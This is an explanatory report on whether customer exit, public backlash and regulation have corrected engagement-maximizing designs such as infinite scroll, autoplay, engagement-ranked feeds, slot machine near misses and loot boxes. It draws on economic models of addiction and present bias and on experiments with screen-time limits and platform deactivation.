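# Whether markets and public backlash corrected engagement-maximizing design in social media and gambling

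## The designs, and what would count as correcting them

Engagement-maximizing design is design that a company chooses because it increases how long people use a product, how often they return or how much they pay, whether or not users would endorse the result on reflection. Social media and video companies built endless feeds and videos that play automatically. Makers of gambling machines built games that take a new bet every few seconds, and video game companies later sold randomized prizes inside their games. Critics have attacked these designs for years, and very large numbers of people still use them. Did lost customers, public anger or law make the companies change them? The answer depends on what each design does and what would count as a real change to it.

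### Feeds, autoplay and notifications

Infinite scroll is a feed that loads more items as the user nears the bottom, so that there is no last page. It began as a convenience. Williams (2012), in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, recounts inventing it at Microsoft in 2005 with two colleagues, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago, for the company's image search. The three had been looking through records of what users did. In ordinary web search, users stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of queries. In image search the figure was 43%, and the team had to count as far as page eight to reach 75%. People who wanted pictures were clicking "next" again and again, so the team took the click away. (The feed was not really infinite. It stopped at 1,000 images.)

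The designer Aza Raskin produced a separate version of infinite scroll in 2006. *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces from the Institute of Network Cultures, records that it had the same aim of sparing people the click to the next page. In *I regret it*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, Raskin says he regrets the design and was blind to how companies would use it to capture attention. He estimates that it takes up half a million human lifetimes every month, but the figure is his own and is weak evidence. The mechanism that saves an image searcher a click also removes the point at which someone scrolling through an entertainment feed might have stopped.

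Autoplay removes a stopping point too. On Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach, and if the viewer does nothing for five seconds, the episode starts. With autoplay off, the button still appears but the viewer has to press it. Some slot machines similarly begin the next spin without a new action by the player.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effects of autoplay on 76 American users, half of whom switched it off for 10 to 17 days. The researchers compared both groups' viewing logs with the previous six months, when participants had watched about 50 minutes a day in sessions of about 56 minutes. Switching autoplay off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the control group and shortened sessions by nearly 18 minutes. The sample was small, and daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, though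 by much less among people without autoplay. The result for session length is easier to trust, because the control group's sessions stayed about as long as before.

Push notifications appear on a phone's screen while the app is closed, and tapping one opens the app. Some carry news the user wants, such as a friend's reply, while others exist mainly to bring the user back. Notifications affect how often people return, whereas infinite scroll and autoplay affect how long they stay.

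What the user finds in the feed depends on ranking. Large platforms mostly do not show posts in the order in which people wrote them. A statistical model, trained on past behaviour, predicts how likely this particular user is to like, answer or share each post. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan set out the arithmetic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, after Twitter published its formula in 2023. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

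score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Suppose a feed ranks posts by predicted reactions, counting a like as 1 and a reply as 10 (the weights are invented). A pleasant photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A provocative remark with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45, so it ranks higher. Twitter, now X, still ranks posts this way. The code that X (2026) released covers fifteen predicted actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting, and one of the fifteen is dwelling on a post. Narayanan had warned that ranking on such involuntary signals favours material people "can't help rubbernecking".

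Companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because they can sell users' attention to advertisers, as an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. This tuning doesn't necessarily give users what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked each of 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

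### Slot machines and loot boxes

The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons peck fast and steadily when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks. When the food stops, they keep pecking far longer than pigeons that had received food for every peck. A reward on such a schedule is called a variable reward, and the slot machine is the clearest commercial example. Critics often say that a social feed is another, since a good post turns up after an unpredictable number of dull ones. That comparison is looser, because nobody sets a payout rate for good posts the way slot machine designers set one for wins.

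Speed determines how many of these rewards and losses fit into an hour. *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* (Leino, Torsheim and colleagues, 2014) analysed the records of all 31,109 people who used Norway's state-run Multix gambling terminals in January 2010. Six of the eight games allowed a new bet every three seconds. Features of the games, such as the share of stakes paid back and the size of wins, predicted the number of bets better than the player's age or sex did. But there were only eight games, and players chose among them freely, so the study can't establish whether these features caused the difference in betting. Games with less frequent wins also attracted more bets, which is the opposite of what a simple learning explanation would predict.

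A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, as when two jackpot symbols land on the line and the third stops just above it. Manufacturers can weight the reels so that this happens more often than it would by chance. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing at no cost to the machine's owner, and the idea persisted. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies and found good evidence that near misses excite players and make them say they want to continue.

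Whether near misses make players gamble more is much less certain. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, point out that in one well-known experiment a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, as it never does on an ordinary machine. Their own tests on pigeons and people found no effect. Other researchers still hold that near misses prolong play. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, a simulation study, repeats a finding that they do so most when they occur on 30% of spins. In the original experiment, players made about ten further spins on average at that rate, compared with six or seven at lower and higher rates, but the variation within each group was larger than the group's average. Pisklak and colleagues also report that an attempt to replicate the finding gave inconsistent results.

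The evidence is firmer for the loss disguised as a win, a result that pays back less than the stake but comes with sounds and lights. For example, a £1 spin on a machine with 20 lines is really 20 bets of 5p. If 19 lose and one pays eight times its stake, the machine flashes, plays a fanfare and adds 40p to the balance, even though the player has lost 60p on the spin. These sums are invented, but they follow an illustration in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, in which a player bets 20 cents and gets 15 back.

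Slot machines often celebrate payouts that are smaller than the bet. People who bet on every available line, as players tend to do, see more of these disguised losses than real wins, according to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*. Five of the studies that Barton and colleagues reviewed found that players then overestimate how often they have won. British rules now forbid online slots from celebrating these losses.

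A loot box puts the same schedule inside a video game. The player opens a box, often after paying, and chance decides what is in it. If the wanted item appears in one box out of a hundred and each box costs £2, getting it takes £200 on average. But about 37% of players who open a hundred boxes will still not have the item (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and their next box is no more likely to contain it than the first was. Slot machines pay out money, but many games give prizes that the player cannot exchange for it.

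### What counts as a correction

Companies under pressure over a design have several things they can do, and some cost them far less than others.

| Response | On a feed or video service | On a slot machine or in a game | Correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | The feed has an end; videos wait for a press | Losses get no fanfare; the game sells items outright | Yes, if it lasts |
| Change the default | Autoplay stays off until the user turns it on | Automatic spins stay off until the player turns them on | Yes, if it lasts, though weaker |
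| Add an optional tool | An off switch, a break reminder | A spending limit that players may set | No |
| Add a label | A notice about time spent | Published odds for each prize | No |
| Do nothing | The design stays, perhaps with a promise | The design stays, perhaps with a promise | No |

Weakening a feature, for instance by slowing slot-game spins, counts as removal if it takes away what caused the harm. A new default is a borderline case. It counts as a correction because it changes everyone's experience without requiring them to act, but users can undo it and companies can nag them to do so.

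This report does not count optional tools as corrections. Some people benefit from them, but they help only people who suspect a problem, find the tool and use it. Netflix, for example, added an off switch for autoplay in 2020, but left autoplay on by default and put the switch in account settings that viewers can reach only through a web browser. In the Netflix experiment, 92% of participants usually watched on a television.

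Reminders require less of the user, but they also have limits. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long trial with 104 people, using an app that interrupted them after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling but left the feed unchanged. A plain pop-up suggesting a break stopped people fastest, and it worked best for the most impulsive participants. But people's opinion of it dropped quickly if they did not act on it at once, and earlier studies had found that users dismissed timers and switched reminders off.

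The measure also depends on where the pressure came from. A market correction comes from customers leaving, spending less or moving to a rival. Backlash is public anger, expressed through the press, campaigns, leaks or organised complaint, and has no legal force of its own. Law binds the company whatever its customers think. In practice the three overlap. A press campaign can drive customers away and also lead to a bill in parliament, and a company may change a design because it expects the bill to pass. Dates and geography help to separate them. If a company changes a design only in the countries that passed a rule, the rule is the likely cause.

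### Harm that users do not notice

Markets deal well with some defects, without anyone having to organise a campaign or pass a law. When an app crashes, the user notices, knows which product to blame and can try another. The company notices too, because people who cannot open an app stop using it.

Autoplay gives no such signal. Before the Netflix experiment began, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they watched. Nobody can observe how long they would have watched that evening without autoplay, so the extra minutes look like a choice. In the company's figures, a feature that keeps people longer than they meant to stay looks like a success. The disguised loss goes further by distorting how often the product seems to pay, which is the information a customer would use to judge it. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, replaced the cheerful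 sound that accompanied these results with a negative one, and players began to respond to them more as they did to losses.

Unnoticed extra use, such as twenty-one minutes of television, is not necessarily harmful. About half of the people who had switched autoplay off for the Netflix experiment planned to turn it back on, mostly because they found it convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. Still, 62% of all participants had said beforehand that they did not like content to play automatically, even though autoplay was on in their accounts. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users and found that autoplay and recommendations mainly weakened people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. So some users do notice, at least when a researcher asks, but plenty of people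 who know that they scroll too much still fail to stop.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can establish whether customers would discipline a company under stated assumptions about what they know and how they choose, but not whether they actually did. Experiments can isolate a feature's effect on participants, usually over days or weeks, but they leave out how companies and rivals would respond. Studying those responses requires market histories, which show whether a product without the feature won customers. These histories are hard to interpret because a small rival can fail for many reasons unrelated to its design.

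Case histories of leaks and revolts show the order of events and sometimes a company's internal reasons. Cases become famous partly because the outrage had some effect, so they are a poor guide to how often outrage works. Compliance audits check whether companies did what a rule or a promise required, but a company can comply fully with a rule that helps nobody. Before-and-after data come closer to measuring the outcomes that matter, such as money lost, provided a comparison rules out an existing trend and someone has checked for displacement, meaning that spending moved to another product. Courts and regulators can compel companies to hand over documents that no outside researcher would see. Their findings deserve more weight than the complaints that start a case, which are untested allegations.

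## Why customers who keep choosing a product may not discipline it

### The case for trusting the customer

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If somebody opens the same app every evening for three years when they could read a book instead, then on this view they prefer the app. They would switch to the book if the company made the app worse. Complaints count for less than behaviour, because people can complain without giving anything up.

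Habit-forming products look like an obvious exception, but Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that they fit the same framework. In their model, what a person gets out of consuming something today depends on how much they have consumed before. Past consumption builds up a stock, S. New consumption, c, adds to it, and it fades at a rate δ:

change in S = c − δS

Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. If the habit is harmful, greater past consumption makes the person worse off but also makes them want to consume more. Becker and Murphy list gambling among the things that addict some people, along with liquor, jogging and religion.

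The consumer in this model foresees all the future harm from a dose. The "full price" of the dose is its market price plus the money value of that harm, and the consumer takes it only if it is worth that much. So if a manufacturer made a slot machine more harmful, players who knew about the change would play less, just as if the price had gone up. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but say they would be "even more unhappy" without the product. On this theory, a government should regulate addictive goods only to limit the harm that users do to other people.

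There is evidence that addicts look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per head 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Among men aged 21 to 24, smoking rates fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although smoking-related diseases were decades away for them. Congress also took cigarette advertisements off television in those years, so the decline can't all be attributed to the report. Becker and Murphy's theory also predicts that people cut down as soon as they expect a price rise. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier support for this prediction was very fragile, then ran a better test using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet begun to collect. Consumption dropped before the taxes took effect. But Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette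 Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically.

Dissatisfied customers can also complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that both can discipline a company whose quality slips. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled voice as an informal bargain between a company and its customers, and tested the model on tweets to major American airlines. They show that voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets. This may not help users of the large social networks, even though they have few alternatives, because the extra viewing that autoplay causes is harder to notice than a late flight.

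### Present bias and the demand for limits

Looking ahead is not enough to make people stick to their plans. Suppose an evening session on an app gives a user 10 units of enjoyment now and costs 14 tomorrow, in lost sleep and a bad morning. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, and this user counts anything in the future at 0.6 of its value. With the phone in hand, the session is worth

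10 − 0.6 × 14 = 10 − 8.4 = +1.6

so the user opens the app. A day ahead, both the enjoyment and the cost are in the future, and the same session is worth

0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4

so the user plans to skip it. The user learned nothing new in between. The plan fails because the enjoyment has moved into the present.

Ordinary impatience does not make people depart from their plans. Suppose that each day of delay multiplied a value by 0.6, as in a standard model with a constant discount rate. Seen from a day ahead, the session would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.36 × 14 = +0.96, which is still positive, so this user would plan to scroll and then do so. Becker and Murphy's consumers can be very impatient, but they do what they planned. The response to announced cigarette taxes does not rule out present bias, because a present-biased smoker still gives the future some weight.

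Consider a user who could lock an app after ten at night. If they foresee their own behaviour, they know that without the lock they will have a session they now value at −2.4, so they will accept the lock if the money and trouble it takes amount to less than 2.4. A user who doesn't foresee it expects to skip the session anyway. They value tomorrow evening at zero with or without the lock, so the lock is worth nothing to them, and they won't spend even two minutes in a settings menu to set it. They scroll the next evening and make the same plan again for the evening after. The company therefore sees little demand for limits.

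Foresight helps less if users can remove the lock on request, because removing it is worth 1.6 to them at ten o'clock. A rival app with a built-in stopping point appeals to users who know their weakness and choose between the apps a day ahead. Users who misjudge themselves see no difference in advance, because they expect to stop early on either app. At the moment of use, everyone in this example prefers the endless app.

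Heavy use is not always a mistake. If the session did 9 units of harm the next day instead of 14, the user would want it both in advance and at the time. If it did 17, they would turn it down even with the phone in hand. The user breaks a plan only when the harm is between 10 and about 16.7, so even strongly present-biased customers will reject a product that hurts them badly enough. They will tolerate moderate harms, which can still add up if they recur every evening.

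Companies can set prices to profit from these mistakes. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed in 2004 that when a product's pleasures come before its drawbacks, companies profit by charging little to join and more than cost for each use, because customers underestimate how much they will use the product. Customers who know themselves better can join at the low price and then limit their use.

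### Why rivals do not expose the trick

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a company in a competitive market may not try to win a rival's customers by telling them about costs they have overlooked, even if advertising is free. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it at $80 and makes up the difference on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which for simplicity cost it nothing to provide. Guests spend $20 on these extras without having considered them when they booked.

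A competitor named Transparent charges $100 with free extras, and warns the public about Hilton. A guest who hears the warning can avoid Hilton's charges for extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. Staying at Hilton then costs the guest $80 + $10 = $90, against $100 at Transparent, so the guest stays at Hilton. Transparent has paid for a warning that benefits Hilton's customers and costs Hilton money but brings Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

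A game that is free to download and earns its money from loot boxes has a similar structure. Players who learn the odds and can resist the boxes get a free game, paid for by the players who buy them. If a studio that sells a game without boxes for £40 publicized those odds, many of the people it educated would keep playing the free game.

The argument depends on the extras being easy to avoid. If avoiding them cost the guest more than $20, an informed guest would spend $100 at either hotel, and Transparent could at least compete. The people who spend the most on loot boxes or slot machines may find them very hard to resist, so an honest rival might attract them. But they would have to know they had this difficulty and choose the rival before they were tempted.

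### Rivals and the fight for attention

Even users who understand their own interests may stay on a social network when they would all be better off moving to another, because leaving alone means losing the benefit of having their friends there. Suppose eleven friends use the same network, and each gets 1 unit of benefit from each of the other ten. A calmer feed elsewhere would give each of them 3 more units. If all eleven moved together, each would gain 3, but a user who moved alone would gain 3 and lose 10.

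People differ in how much they care about how many others use a platform. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models a market in which users weigh a network's size against the quality of its posts. Users who care about size more than a certain cutoff choose the bigger platform, and the rest choose the one with better posts. A better rival can therefore attract users without displacing the larger network, although several calmer social apps have failed.

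More competition can even make things worse. *Addictive Platforms* (2022), by Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim, models platforms that can make their services more addictive, which lowers what people get from joining but makes each further minute more attractive once they have joined. Culverhouse's *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*, a summary from Kim's business school, gives intrusive notifications as an example. When attention is scarce, a company gains by taking users' time from its rivals, so competition makes platforms more addictive and lowers their quality. Limiting how long people can use the platforms may reduce addictiveness and leave users better off, and so may letting platforms charge for access. The model shows that adding competitors is not automatically a remedy, but it doesn't show that actual social media markets meet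 its conditions.

### Long sessions as a signal of what users want

The companies discussed so far have been chasing profit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping somebody would take them away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry.

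Their user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item in the feed is worth v on average to the reflective side and takes time worth W. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. But with probability p the item triggers the impulsive side, which moves straight on to the next one without asking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". A session therefore has two parts. For the first 1/(1 − q) items, on average, the user is getting something out of it. Then the reflective side has had enough, and the impulsive side keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items, which only waste time. Adding up the two parts gives

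expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

On reflection, the user can work out the net benefit in advance, and stays away altogether if it is negative. The table shows the formulas' results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
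| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Better content instead | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of ten items, but one gives the user a net benefit of 10 and the other gives none. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions get steadily longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

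Moreish content can also be good, and in another version of the model, items that appeal to the impulsive side are more valuable to the reflective side too. Engagement and benefit then rise together at first, but benefit later falls as engagement keeps rising. Even in this version, a platform that maximizes engagement drives the user's benefit to zero.

Unlike the user who buys no lock, this user makes no mistake about the future and can credibly threaten to leave. That threat ensures only that the user ends up no worse off than without the platform. The model has only one platform. A strong rival would make leaving more attractive and force the platform to offer better terms, if users could switch without losing their friends.

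A user might instead train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective side commits in advance to a way of engaging, such as skipping tempting posts, so that the platform learns from that behavior and adjusts what it shows. The approach assumes that the reflective side can keep the commitment, which present bias makes difficult.

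### A few customers bring in most of the money

These models mostly treat customers as alike, but companies earn more from some than from others. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed 139,152 accounts at seven large British operators over the year to June 2019, weighted to represent about 10 million. They ranked customers by how much they staked in total and added up each group's losses, which are the operators' earnings.

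| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 10% | 79.0% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% |

Some gambling products depend more heavily on their biggest customers than many other businesses do. In virtual casino games, the top 1% of customers supplied almost 60% of revenue. By comparison, Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers brought in 67% of sales on average.

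On these figures, an average customer in the top 1% brought in about 3,700 times as much revenue as an average customer in the bottom half. If the entire bottom half had closed their accounts, the operators would have lost half a percent of their revenue. Losing one in ten of the top 1% would have cost them about seven times as much. A feature that irritates millions of casual players can therefore be profitable if it keeps a few thousand heavy ones playing, and the company has little financial reason to respond when ordinary customers leave.

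People can stake heavily without being harmed. Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in the year, but much of that was restaked winnings, and a typical loss was a few thousand pounds, which some of them could afford. Forrest and McHale still judge the risk of harm in this group to be well above average. The figures also don't apply to social networks, which earn mostly from advertisers.

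Later events in Britain fit this incentive. The large operators began to shed high-spending customers, and their gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings paid out) fell by about 16% even though active accounts rose. Companies don't usually give up their best customers, and Forrest and McHale suggest that these operators did so because of regulation. Operators incurred £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, and they expected tougher rules to follow. They could hardly have made up the lost revenue from casual players, because a bet is the same product at any stake and there is no premium version to sell.

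### Predictions that separate the two views

Some familiar observations fit both rational addiction and present bias. Becker and Murphy predict that rational addicts with strong addictions will quit suddenly and completely, so such quitting is not evidence against their theory. Weak demand for limits doesn't show that people are content, because a rational planner doesn't want a limit, and neither does a present-biased user who expects to show self-control tomorrow.

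Users' forecasts of their own use are more revealing. People who plan consistently should be right on average, while those who overlook their present bias should keep predicting less use than they end up with. Paying for a binding limit also suggests inconsistent planning, because a consistent planner has no reason to pay to have an option removed. Becker and Murphy themselves contrast their consistent planner with theories in which one side of a person restricts the choices of the other. Researchers have measured what people would pay, or would have to be paid, to give up a social network.

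In the small Netflix experiment, having to press a button before the next episode made a considerable difference. It should have made very little if viewers were choosing each episode because they wanted it, so the result is hard to reconcile with careful planning.

The two views also imply different outcomes when a law removes a heavily used feature. If Becker and Murphy are right, heavy users should feel worse off, look for the nearest substitute and want the feature back. If present bias is the better account, much of the lost use should not reappear elsewhere, and many of the heaviest users should be glad of the rule once they have lived with it. The market view also predicts that a service without the feature will win customers and that competitors will copy it. If customers misjudge themselves, or can't move without their friends, companies are likely to keep the feature until a regulator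 makes it too expensive, and longest where revenue depends on a few heavy users.

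## Experiments on whether people want the use they choose

### Limits, bonuses and forecasts

Present bias should show up when people predict their own use and when they are offered a binding limit on it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested both on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. For about three months in 2020, an app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

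A randomly chosen group could set a daily limit on each of these apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override it when their time ran out. Participants earned nothing for setting limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and the effect faded only slightly. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which someone who already sticks to their plans would have little reason to do.

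Participants without limits also forecast their use incorrectly. They underestimated it over the following three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. They underestimated it in every survey. The error is small compared with the 22 minutes that the limits removed, which suggests that most participants knew they had a self-control problem but lacked a good way to act on it.

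That makes the low use of ordinary screen-time tools weak evidence that people are content with their screen time. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), notes that most large platforms and phones offer such tools but few people use them, partly because companies put them deep in settings menus. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let users override a limit immediately. In the experiment, by contrast, surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted, and the researchers expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The market has responded with apps from small companies that impose a pause before a tempting app opens, but these are optional and leave the feed unchanged.

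Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which is habit formation of the kind Becker and Murphy described.

Participants learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. A forward-looking user would have started cutting down immediately, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Participants barely cut down early, if at all, and their response was about 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who take full account of habit. Yet they had correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the bonus ended, so they understood the habit but mostly ignored it in their daily decisions.

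Allcott and colleagues then estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. That is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits because, in their model, extra use today strengthens the habit of using the apps tomorrow, and this builds up over time. The 22 minutes were measured on people's phones, while the rest of the estimate depends on assumptions, such as that the habit fades at a steady rate. They think 31% is conservative, since most of the alternatives they tried gave a larger figure.

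Individuals also differed widely from the average. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The economists estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across all American social media users. But they cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans, so people can use a service much more than they would like and still be better off with it than without it.

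### Whether quitting makes people happier

If part of this use is unwanted, people who stop should feel some benefit. Allcott and Gentzkow, with the economists Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer, tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by having people deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Deactivation raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and people who felt worse at the start gained more.

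Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that everyone experienced deactivation. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

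Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook gain would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to just above the 52nd. It is about 22% of the average gain from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram gain is about 15%. After the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they were testing, the Instagram result missed the threshold for statistical significance they had set in advance.

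Earlier trials had mostly found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues compared their results with seven experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Estimates ranged from 0.02 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 151, to 0.47 in a sample of 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise studies, was 0.11. Estimates from trials of that size can easily be much too high or too low, so the large experiment is the better guide to the average effect.

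When the study spread online as a shocking result, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) replied that it contained little evidence that social media hurts its users. It also noted that eight of the 27 co-authors were researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. Under the project's terms, however, Meta could not block publication, and the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Sceptics have a good case on the average effect, but some groups may be worse affected than the average. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs a new test.

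Some participants agreed to phone tracking, which also showed what replaced the lost use. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, with no clear fall in their total. Much of the time went to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, so the experiment compared Facebook more with its rivals than with time off the phone.

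Such heavy displacement is only weak evidence for Becker and Murphy's model. Heavy users in that model should switch to the nearest substitute, but a present-biased person who loses one tempting app and still has six others on the same phone will probably switch too. The result is clearer evidence against rules that cover a single app.

Mood is an imperfect measure of whether people want what they are doing, because somebody can regret an hour of scrolling without being depressed. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the bonus did not significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, but people reported better concentration and were less likely to say that they used their phones longer than they intended.

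### When everyone quits together

Participants in the deactivation trials also left while nearly all their friends stayed, which matters more for social networks than for most products. Economists often value a free service by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) show how misleading that price can be when being the only person without the product is itself unpleasant.

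They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram, in three steps.

1. How much would you need to receive to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you need if all the other participating students at your university were also being paid to deactivate?
3. Would you want all participating students, including you, to deactivate, and would you pay for that or need to receive money to accept it?

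In the second step, the other students leave regardless of what the respondent decides, so the respondent chooses between staying on an emptier network and leaving it. The third step compares a campus where the participants have all left with one where they have all stayed. Real money depended on the answers, and chance set the price of the deal, so respondents gained nothing by exaggerating. The researchers also told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of students at their university signed up.

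| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to quit alone | Need to receive $59 | Need to receive $47 |
| Users, to quit when the other participants are quitting | Need to receive $40 | Need to receive $36 |
| Users, to have all participants quit together | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |
| Non-users, to have the participants quit | Would pay $67 | Would pay $39 |

The drop between the first two rows reflects the ordinary network effect, since an app is less useful when friends are leaving it. The change of sign in the third row reflects the collective trap, in which 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would be better off, by their own valuation, if the product did not exist.

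Some subtraction shows how both answers can be sincere. Set the value of a month in which nobody has TikTok at zero. Call the value of being on it with everyone else U, and the value of being off it while everyone else is on it N. The first step measures the difference between them, and the third measures U alone:

U − N = 59

U = −28

so N = −28 − 59 = −87

The average user loses $28 from TikTok's existence but would lose $87 by being the only person without it, so they keep the account. This is a rough illustration, because it treats the participating students as if they were everybody. Even a user with perfect self-control and accurate expectations would stay, and an app blocker would not help.

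Students might have given these answers because they dislike technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with navigation apps, and people still placed a positive value on them when everyone would lose them together. This is evidence against a general dislike of digital products, but weaker evidence against disapproval of other people's scrolling, because few people object to their friends' use of maps. The students' own explanations are better evidence for the trap. Users who stayed on a platform they would rather see disappear most often gave the fear of missing out as their reason.

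Students estimated a roughly 45% chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen. Such doubt could have made their answers careless, but students who thought the deactivation more likely gave more negative valuations. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) published the final version in the *American Economic Review* with the same pattern, in which valuations were positive when students considered deactivating alone and negative when they considered everyone deactivating together.

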